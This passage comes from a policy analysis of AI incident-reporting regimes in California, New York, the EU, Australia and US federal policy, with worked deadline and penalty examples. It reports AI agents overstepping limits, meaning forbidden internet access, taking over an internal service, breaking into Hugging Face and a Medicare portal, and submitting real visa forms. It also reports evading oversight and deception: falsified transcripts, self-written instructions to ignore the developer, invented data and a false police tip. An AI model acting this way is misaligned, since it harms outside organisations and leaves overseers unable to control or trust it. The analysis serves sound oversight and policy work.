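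Even so, a report on the breach would have achieved little. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its reporting deadline would have been 23 July, two days after it told the public. SB 1047 might have been more useful for the events before the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the signals it missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

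| What OpenAI noticed | Date | A 72-hour deadline | Days before the breach of Hugging Face began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 43 |
| Suspicious activity from a hacking evaluation | 27 June | 30 June | 11 |
| Administrator-level compromise of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 3 |

These deadlines apply only if each event counted as an incident under SB 1047 and the people who saw it recognised what it was. The second condition is doubtful, because the message board and its significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. An official who received the third report would have had three days to read and understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop. The May report would have given the state a realistic chance to ask questions. SB 53 required none of the three reports unless the events met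 its deception criterion.

### Other incidents of 2026

The German wiki incident involved more agents than the Hugging Face breach but did far less damage. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative site for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such events. It said the industry had no established standard for doing so, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

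Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar cases. It reviewed more than 141,000 of its records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In October it disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. Hoefer recounts that a model had been told to fill in a practice version of a State Department form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. Meta has also disclosed cases of unauthorised access, and Bot Mutiny lists an OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal.

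| Incident | Harm | Who disclosed it | Delay | Duty to report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Intrusion into production systems; private code copied | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days after the breach ended; 8 days for OpenAI | California: no, according to Cal OES. EU: disputed, but OpenAI notified | OpenAI; Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, May to July | Thousands of unwanted edits; no measurable harm shown | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it about two months after it ended | California: no. EU: unclear, but OpenAI reported | ABC Color; The Next Web |
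| Anthropic models at three organisations | Unauthorised access | Anthropic | Came to light after OpenAI's July disclosure | California: no. EU: disputed | Mission Local; Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic model's 20 visa applications, May to August | None processed; no compromise of government systems | Anthropic | Up to about five months | Probably none | Hoefer |
| Anthropic model's false police tip, July | False information sent to police | Anthropic | About three months | Probably none | Hoefer |
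| Meta systems at outside organisations | Unauthorised access | Meta | Came to light after OpenAI's July disclosure | California: no | Mission Local |

The "probably none" answers are based on the wording of the laws, since no authority appears to have ruled on those two cases. The police tip also shows how much a harm trigger depends on luck. If officers had acted on the tip and injured somebody, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control causing bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same.

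### What the known cases leave out

The table contains only incidents that somebody chose to disclose or happened to find, so it can't show how often incidents occur or which company is the most careless. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and discloses eight, while another has 40 and discloses two. The first will look four times as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents.

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had none. By September, Meta had disclosed some. Anyone who ranked the companies by their disclosures in July would have mistaken Meta's silence for a clean record, and might now be making the same mistake about the others.

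SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, so Cal OES could also hold reports that are not publicly known. The known cases therefore cannot establish that the law has produced no reports, but they do include one incident, the Hugging Face breach, for which the law did not require a report on the state's own reading.

### GovAI's recommendations and California's reply

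In its brief of 18 September, written by Zaheed Kara, GovAI concludes that current regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents like these, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
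4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near-miss reporting and an explicit rule on evaluation and internal use address the gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed most clearly. Near-miss reporting could have captured the warnings from May to July, and the rule would settle most of the argument about the research model in the EU. A way to trace agents would have helped Hugging Face, which investigated for days without knowing whose agents they were. Preserving data matters more once agents have learned to falsify their own transcripts.

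The third recommendation goes further than anything in California or EU law. METR's inquiry took place because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI set its scope. The last recommendation responds to a failure in which OpenAI repaired the flaws it found on 5 July, but agents found another way out within days.

OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for strengthening SB 53. Newsom's office points out that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. Cal OES has been more defensive. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

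That is a good reason not to collect a report each time a criminal steals an employee's password, but it doesn't justify excluding the Hugging Face case, in which the developer's own models carried out the attack. The legislature could keep the distinction by removing the injury requirement from the loss-of-control limb when a model breaks into somebody else's systems. OpenAI would then have had to report the breach, but a developer would not have to report ordinary hackers stealing its payroll records.

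## Deadlines, contents and evidence

The Hugging Face breach became public within days. When another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, the government heard nothing for almost three months, then received a short email to a public inbox. A reporting law has to set a deadline, name a recipient and list what the report must contain, as well as define an incident.

### The Medicare portal case

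The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs the incident from OpenAI's account and press reports. OpenAI had asked an experimental, internal-only model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, and on 18 June it gained access to non-public parts of the service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI says the model did not access anyone's individual records.

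OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

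The agency therefore lost another 12 days after OpenAI sent its notice. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that officials could manage the inbox better and said it tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Andrew Charlton, an assistant technology minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report was not.

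### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the event, from its discovery, or from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe it happened. None of the main regimes counts from the event, since a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, which may be the police. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. The amended Act kept the 72-hour deadline.

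Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk systems, which vary by type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Article 55 requires frontier developers to report "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. These are similar to Article 73's, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

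China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines, but they put the duty on whoever operates the affected network. Most operators have four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident. In the Medicare case, the operator was Services Australia.

The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had covered the Medicare access, though probably none of them did. OpenAI has said only that it found the activity in mid-August, so the table uses 15 August as the discovery date.

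| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Due date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 30 August |
| California, SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses the danger | 16 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Knowledge or reasonable belief (2025 text) | 18 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Awareness of the incident | 17, 25 or 30 August |
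| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 20 August |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Discovery by the network's operator | 11 September, when Services Australia read the email |

OpenAI's email on 10 September would have missed every deadline that applies to a developer. It would have met even a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the access on 26 August or later, which is probably too late to be described as mid-August.

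But on these dates, 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything, so even the strictest deadline could have shortened the delay by at most 26 days. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have brought the notice forward by 12 days, far less than if OpenAI had noticed its agent's behaviour in June.

The word "discover" is also ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer sees suspicious commands on 15 August, but the company's lawyers don't conclude until 5 September that they amount to a reportable incident. If that conclusion counts as discovery, California's deadline would be 20 September, and a notice on 10 September would be early. A reasonable-belief test makes that delay harder to justify, because the reporting period can begin while the company is still investigating.

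### What Australia has decided

Australian law set no such deadline for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that it was currently up to them whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main ones. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" on matters including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The fourth is to explore ways to support prompt reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting companies that disclose them. It is based on Australia's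 "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. The eighth is to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Ministers accepted a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting, whereas Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Australia would introduce it. The third recommendation doesn't say how many days a company should have to report or when that period would begin. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government expects to give more details of its AI standards by the end of 2026 and put them to Parliament in 2027. Outsiders can't check the recommendations against the evidence because the government has withheld the full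 review, which Albanese suggested it did for national security reasons.

### A short notice first, then a full report

OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account. Bot Mutiny reports that the company now accepts it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. A law can avoid this delay by requiring developers to first send a short notice of what they know, then a fuller analysis when they have one.

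The first notice lets the recipient limit the damage. OpenAI's model had retrieved credentials from the Medicare service. If the agency had known, it could have changed them in August, closed the route the model used and saved its own server records. None of these steps required OpenAI to know why the model had behaved as it did.

Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete report and complete it later. The Code of Practice requires a company to update the authorities at least every four weeks after its initial report until it has resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's first report on the Medicare access would have been due by 20 August and its first update by 17 September.

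Early reports contain more mistakes, and officials who act on them may waste time or alarm the public. The facts of the Medicare case are still disputed months later. Albanese said the agent wrote data to a government database, OpenAI says it wrote files, and The Record suggested that the files might have been chart images the portal produces whenever someone requests a chart.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a way to make early errors less damaging. For dates and estimates of harm, the company marks whether its answer is known, estimated or unknown. The authority gives each incident an identification number, so officials can link later reports to the first and see which answers changed. A company can then file on the third day without pretending to be certain. It still has to write more than one report, but the first can be a page long.

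Publication is different from notification. Tom's Hardware reports that in September OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which puts cases that affect outside organisations on a "Slow Track". Security concerns can justify delaying publication, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers. They also favour telling the victim at once, because only the victim can repair the flaw.

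### What a useful report contains

An official reading an incident report wants to know what happened, whether it could happen again and whom to warn. For an agent, this requires:

- the model and its version
- the tools and permissions it had
- a log of its actions
- the safeguards that were switched on
- the harm, including harm to people who never used the model
- the cause, or the suspected cause
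- what the developer has done to correct it

With these details about the Medicare case, officials could tell whether customers were using the same model, whether OpenAI had meant the model to run commands on outside servers, and whether OpenAI's fix would stop another agent from running them.

SB 53 requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer could meet these requirements without naming the model. The list is a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. It would work well as the first stage of a longer reporting process, but SB 53 sets no deadline for a second stage.

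The OECD's framework for AI incident reports is much longer, with 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers a system's autonomy, whether several systems interacted, and whether AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it. Reporters can attribute the failure to the data, the model or the wider system, and name affected groups such as children or businesses. Reporters using the European Commission's template give less information about causes at first, because they give the definitive answer in the final report. The template identifies products by details such as a serial number or EU database entry, which would be of little use for an unreleased experimental model.

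Sidhu and colleagues' 2026 template falls between SB 53 and the OECD framework in length. It separates the dates when an incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal. An official reading the Medicare dates side by side would immediately see that the incident went undetected for two months. Reporters using the template also describe what the system did before they try to explain why, and they count affected users and non-users separately.

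This template would still need changes for incidents like those of 2026. It has fields for the model's version, autonomy, tools and safeguards, but none for attaching action logs or describing the correction. Its list of intended uses includes hiring, medical diagnosis and conversation, but not internal research or testing. Its harm categories don't include unauthorised access to a computer. To report the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to tick "other" or choose a category that fits badly, and officials can't easily count incidents filed under "other". The template reflects the paper's focus on failures after deployment, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during research and testing.

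### Preserving the evidence

A developer can complete such a report only if it has kept the records. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, the logs from 18 June would have been gone about a month before anyone looked for them. Developers therefore have to keep records for longer than incidents usually take to be discovered, which was often two months or more in the known cases of 2026.

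Logs could also settle the dispute over what the agent did. The Record found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened the Medicare site to guests, and that the site's own code sent queries through a guest connection, so the agent may simply have followed a route the site offered. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI said that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials, so it doesn't address those claims. Bot Mutiny notes that neither OpenAI nor the government has released the activity logs.

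Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers keep a system's inputs, outputs, version and settings, along with a dated record of changes to its training, safeguards and access to tools. They cite a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan that shows why investigators need both. The framework traces an agent's failure to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools it could use, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. For example, the agent's log might show that it misread an error message, but only the record of changes would show that an engineer gave it wider internet access the week before.

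The records must also be hard to alter, particularly since OpenAI's agents learned to falsify transcripts in July. One standard method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The logging software computes a fingerprint for each entry, e, from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), e_n)

If each log entry's fingerprint is computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, editing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. A developer could include the latest fingerprint in its first notice to the authority. Investigators who obtained the log months later could recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the one in the notice to confirm that nobody had changed the earlier entries since.

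A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software recorded it. If an agent can write its own log, the chain will preserve any false entries the agent makes, so the developer needs to record commands on a separate system that the agent can't reach. Article 73 also protects the model itself. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect later work on the causes.

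### Identifying the agent

The victim of an agent may have logs but not know whom to contact. Services Australia learned from OpenAI's email that an OpenAI model had been on its server. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, separately linked OpenAI to groups of agents that probed an Australian health statistics site and two American ones in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. If each agent had carried a reliable identifier, the sites could have contacted OpenAI months earlier.

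A developer could attach a digital signature to every request its agents send to the internet. The website would check the signature against a public key to learn which company was responsible, and a number in the request would let that company find the right log. The signing has to happen at a gateway outside the agent's control, since an agent that breaks its limits might also remove its signature. If the agent escapes through a route that bypasses the gateway, as some of OpenAI's did in July, its requests will be unsigned. Signatures also do little to trace agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can run without a gateway.

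Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found explicit provisions for "downstream attribution" only in Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA watermarks its models' output, which helps identify an AI-written article but probably not an agent that sends commands to a server. The companies may do more internally than their frameworks describe.

### Privacy and trade secrets

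Complete logs can contain medical questions, private files and passwords from people who had nothing to do with the incident. Removing names does not always protect these people, because attackers can sometimes identify them from the remaining details. Sidhu and colleagues advise developers to collect only what they need to detect and document incidents, but acknowledge that this conflicts with keeping enough to trace a failure. Developers often don't know which details will matter until they investigate.

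Keeping logs conflicts less with privacy in internal tests, which caused most of the incidents in 2026. The log of an agent in a hacking evaluation usually contains no customer conversations, so a law could require complete logs for internal agents and shorter retention or stricter access for customers' chats. An agent that breaks into someone else's system may still copy personal data into its log, and the developer would have to restrict access to that part.

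Trade secrets are a greater concern in internal tests, because the logs may reveal how an unreleased model works or how its developer trains it. SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know, according to Counsel Stack. Investigators could also inspect the full logs at the developer's offices, as they could with security plans, so the authority would hold only the report and the log's fingerprint. But it would have to trust the developer to keep the log, because the fingerprint is useless without it. A duty to preserve logs therefore needs a fixed period and a penalty for destroying them early.

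## Why a developer would report: penalties, protection and detection

A developer usually learns of an incident before any official does, so it can choose to keep quiet. A developer that cares only about money will report when the cost of reporting is less than the cost of being caught hiding the incident, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion thinks there is a 20% chance that an incident it conceals will be discovered. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which the developer takes in about every 13 minutes, so the expected penalty for concealment is $200,000. The EU's maximum for a company of this size is 3% of turnover, which makes the expected penalty $240 million.

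### The penalties in each law

California's Attorney General can seek the $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but only from large frontier developers. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law creates no new liability for the harm an AI system causes. A developer that reports an accident promptly therefore owes nothing under SB 53 for the accident itself.

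| Regime | Maximum penalty for failing to report | Expected penalty at a 20% chance of exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 | Kumayama and colleagues |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $200,000, then $600,000 | The Paypers |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $240 million on a turnover of $40 billion | AI Act, Article 101 |
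| US federal demand of October 2026 | None stated | Unknown | Aydogan |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Even if the European Commission imposed a tenth of it, the developer's expected penalty would still be $24 million, or 120 times California's.

A regulator must also show that the developer had a duty to report. California officials say the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold, so on their reading OpenAI would have faced no penalty for hiding it, however likely it was to get caught.

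### Lawsuits, investigations and reputation

For a large company, a $1 million fine is probably a small part of the cost. Once an incident is known, the developer may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Call that cost L, the penalty for concealment F, and the chance of exposure p. If L is the same whether the developer reports the incident or somebody else exposes it, reporting is cheaper when:

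p × (L + F) > L

Suppose reporting an incident costs the developer $10 million (L), and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being exposed (p). If it is exposed, the developer loses the same $10 million and also pays the penalty. With California's $1 million penalty, concealment therefore costs 0.2 × $11 million = $2.2 million on average. Reporting saves the developer money only if the chance of exposure is above 91%. With the EU's maximum penalty of $1.2 billion, reporting saves money if the chance is above 0.8%.

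In practice L differs between the two cases, because concealment can make the original incident look worse. Regulators penalised Cruise, a robotaxi company, for leaving important facts out of its account of a crash. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki but chose not to disclose it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. After Reuters revealed the episode, OpenAI said it had not considered the activity a security incident and that the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be true, but OpenAI had to make this argument after the public had learned that it chose not to disclose the episode.

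Disclosing an incident can also create legal risk. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, as Mission Local reports. On 5 November the US Department of Justice announced a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement on AI. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will also develop guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. That guidance will encourage reporting if it gives credit for prompt disclosure, but otherwise a company's lawyers may see a candid report mainly as evidence for prosecutors.

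A planned sale of shares, such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026, can encourage or discourage reporting. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, which discourages concealment, but an embarrassing report just before the sale could lower the share price.

One company's report can also increase another's legal risk. Hoefer points out that a body of incident reports would help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. If several developers have reported agents escaping through the same kind of software, the next developer it happens to will find it hard to claim that the escape was unforeseeable. This gives developers a reason to read each other's reports, but it may also make them prefer that nobody files any.

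### Doubts about compliance with SB 53

Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly committee chair who questioned in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53, also said it was "no secret" that when the Legislature passed the law, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report.

Her doubt is not evidence that a company has broken the law. If Cal OES has received no reports, developers may be hiding incidents, or they may have had none that met the narrow definition. Outsiders can't tell which, because the reports are confidential. Cal OES will publish an anonymised summary each year, but a total of zero would fit either explanation.

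### What raises the chance of exposure

Employees are most likely to know about an incident that stays inside a company. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update whistleblowers every month. According to Kumayama and colleagues, if an employee sues and presents evidence of retaliation, the employer must prove it acted for another reason and may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

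Even a small willingness to speak up makes a secret hard to keep when many people know it. If ten employees know about an incident and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

With 50 employees, it is 92%. Real employees share managers and worries about their jobs, so they don't decide independently, and the true figures would probably be lower. The protection also may not cover an engineer who runs hacking tests but has no formal responsibility for risk.

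More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, which suggests that many are willing to disagree with their employers in public. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting an incident to the state when no one else could have done so.

Victims and outside researchers find incidents that leave traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face announced its breach before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it. The chance of exposure may therefore be well above 20% when an agent attacks a stranger's website, but close to zero when a model deceives its developer during training and never reaches the internet, unless an employee talks. Many near misses are of the second kind,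 so a penalty will do least to get developers to report the events that could warn officials early.

Auditors could help with internal incidents if they can choose what to examine. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity it had noticed in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failures. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have disclosed the incident sooner.

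SB 53 doesn't require outside auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord isn't binding, and each company will hire its own auditor. The auditors will add more to the chance of exposure if they can see incident logs without requesting specific ones, and if they may tell the government what they find.

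### Developers that do not look

A developer can also avoid filing reports by not monitoring its agents closely. Suppose its agents cause 50 reportable incidents a year, and each report costs $1 million in staff time, legal advice and follow-up. The developer would spend $40 million on reporting if thorough monitoring found 40 of the incidents, but only $5 million if weak monitoring found five. Weak monitoring would also cost less to run.

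A higher fine for concealment doesn't solve this problem, because the developer isn't hiding anything it knows about. It may make the problem worse, because each incident the developer discovers then exposes it to a larger fine if its lawyers wrongly decide not to report it.

Developers have their own reasons to monitor their models, because they can be harmed too. OpenAI's agents took over one of its internal services before they reached Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI's detection has been slow. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that its models uploaded files to public hosting sites without permission in October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI discovered at least one of these uploads only on 25 May, four to eight months later, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI told Axios that it had lacked sufficient security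 controls to catch such behaviour. There is no sign that it avoided looking on purpose, but a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have treated a deliberate failure to look the same way.

Legislators could fix this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and penalising developers that fall short, even if no incident comes to light. The EU comes closer than California. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them, and Article 101 allows fines for negligent breaches. The Commission could argue that a provider that never looked for incidents was negligent, though it does not appear to have tried this yet. Signatories of the White House accord have promised controls to stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways, but this promise is voluntary.

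A regulator could also set lower penalties when a developer finds an incident before a victim does, so thorough monitoring would save the developer money.

### Safe harbours and confidentiality

Legislators can make reporting more attractive by lowering its cost. In the earlier example, reporting cost $10 million and concealment $2.2 million. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $2 million by protecting the developer from most regulatory action, reporting would be slightly cheaper than concealment, even with California's small fine and a 20% chance of exposure. Without the safe harbour, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper.

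Confidentiality also encourages reporting, because a developer that reports privately avoids some of the bad publicity it would get if a journalist exposed the incident. California's exemption from public records requests partly provides this protection. However, the exemption may not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its logs in a lawsuit, so a safe harbour could do more to reduce the risk of reporting.

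The main objection to safe harbours is that they can shield negligence. A developer might ignore several warnings, let its agents break into a hospital's network, file a report the next morning and escape punishment. If the safe harbour also blocked lawsuits, the hospital would bear the loss. A developer might also report every trivial anomaly to collect as much protection as possible.

A narrower rule avoids much of this by barring officials from using the report itself to punish the developer, while letting them act on evidence from victims, employees or their own inspections. The law could exclude reckless or deliberate conduct, as American aviation rules exclude deliberate violations from the immunity they offer people who report. It could also withdraw protection if the developer fails to fix the fault and the same thing happens again, and leave victims free to sue. Each exception makes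 the safe harbour fairer but less reassuring to a company's lawyers, who have to decide whether it applies before they know all the facts. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours first makes sense because nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers need before they will report candidly.

### Federal demands and offers of relief

American federal policy moved from threats towards relief within about five weeks. It started with a White House framework for advanced models, which companies were shown in early August. The framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies could not photograph or scan the document, so even those that had seen it were relying on memory.

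On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the new role would have.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the task force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents but did not name a penalty. It gave the statement exclusively to Axios, which published it in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The next week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

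Trump said in September that existing criminal and civil law could deal with bad conduct in AI. Such laws may punish a company for causing damage or lying to investigators, but staying silent is generally not an offence unless another law requires the company to speak. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, but it assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI.

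At a meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk attributes this account to an unnamed administration official who spoke to Bloomberg. The official said the standards agencies had used for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

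The administration's own statement about the meeting is narrower. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, it refers to options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. It mentions AI developers only in relation to national standards for reporting. The administration does not appear to have published the guidance to agencies, so it is unclear which companies and incidents the guidance covers. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, calls the policy a 12-month safe harbour, but no published terms make protection depend on a prompt or truthful report.

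Even on Bloomberg's broader account, the protection is limited. A recommendation to federal agencies can't stop Bonta's investigation in California or a victim's lawsuit. A 12-month period is also short compared with the time developers take to find incidents. If an agent broke into a website in September 2027 and its developer noticed in December, the protection might already have ended.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

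Developers can also disclose incidents when they have no legal duty to do so. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of its models' misbehaviour. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to deployment. An incident need not cause harm to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

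The framework is therefore much broader than SB 53. In one of the six cases, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its work, including instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed API keys, which give access to online services, and invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. Nothing in the published accounts suggests anyone was hurt, so California would have required reports only if these cases met its deception test.

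Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving outside organisations, take longer. Fried and Sabin add that OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and that employees who think it should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them.

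These deadlines would be a large improvement. OpenAI published one of the six cases 38 days after discovering it on 9 August, and others 114 days after discovering them on 25 May. But the slowest track applies to the cases that outsiders most need to hear about, and legal or security concerns can delay publication on any track.

OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders also decide which cases to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and an overruled employee can appeal only to other people at the company. OpenAI says the first six reports do not cover all known cases or show how often its models misbehave. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

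OpenAI faces no specific penalty if it breaks its promises under the framework, though consumer protection law might apply if the promises misled the public. Publishing reports also puts it at a disadvantage, because each one makes its models look less safe than those of competitors that don't publish any. A legal duty on every frontier developer to report would reduce that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's Parliament that they would welcome such a duty.

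## What happens after a report arrives

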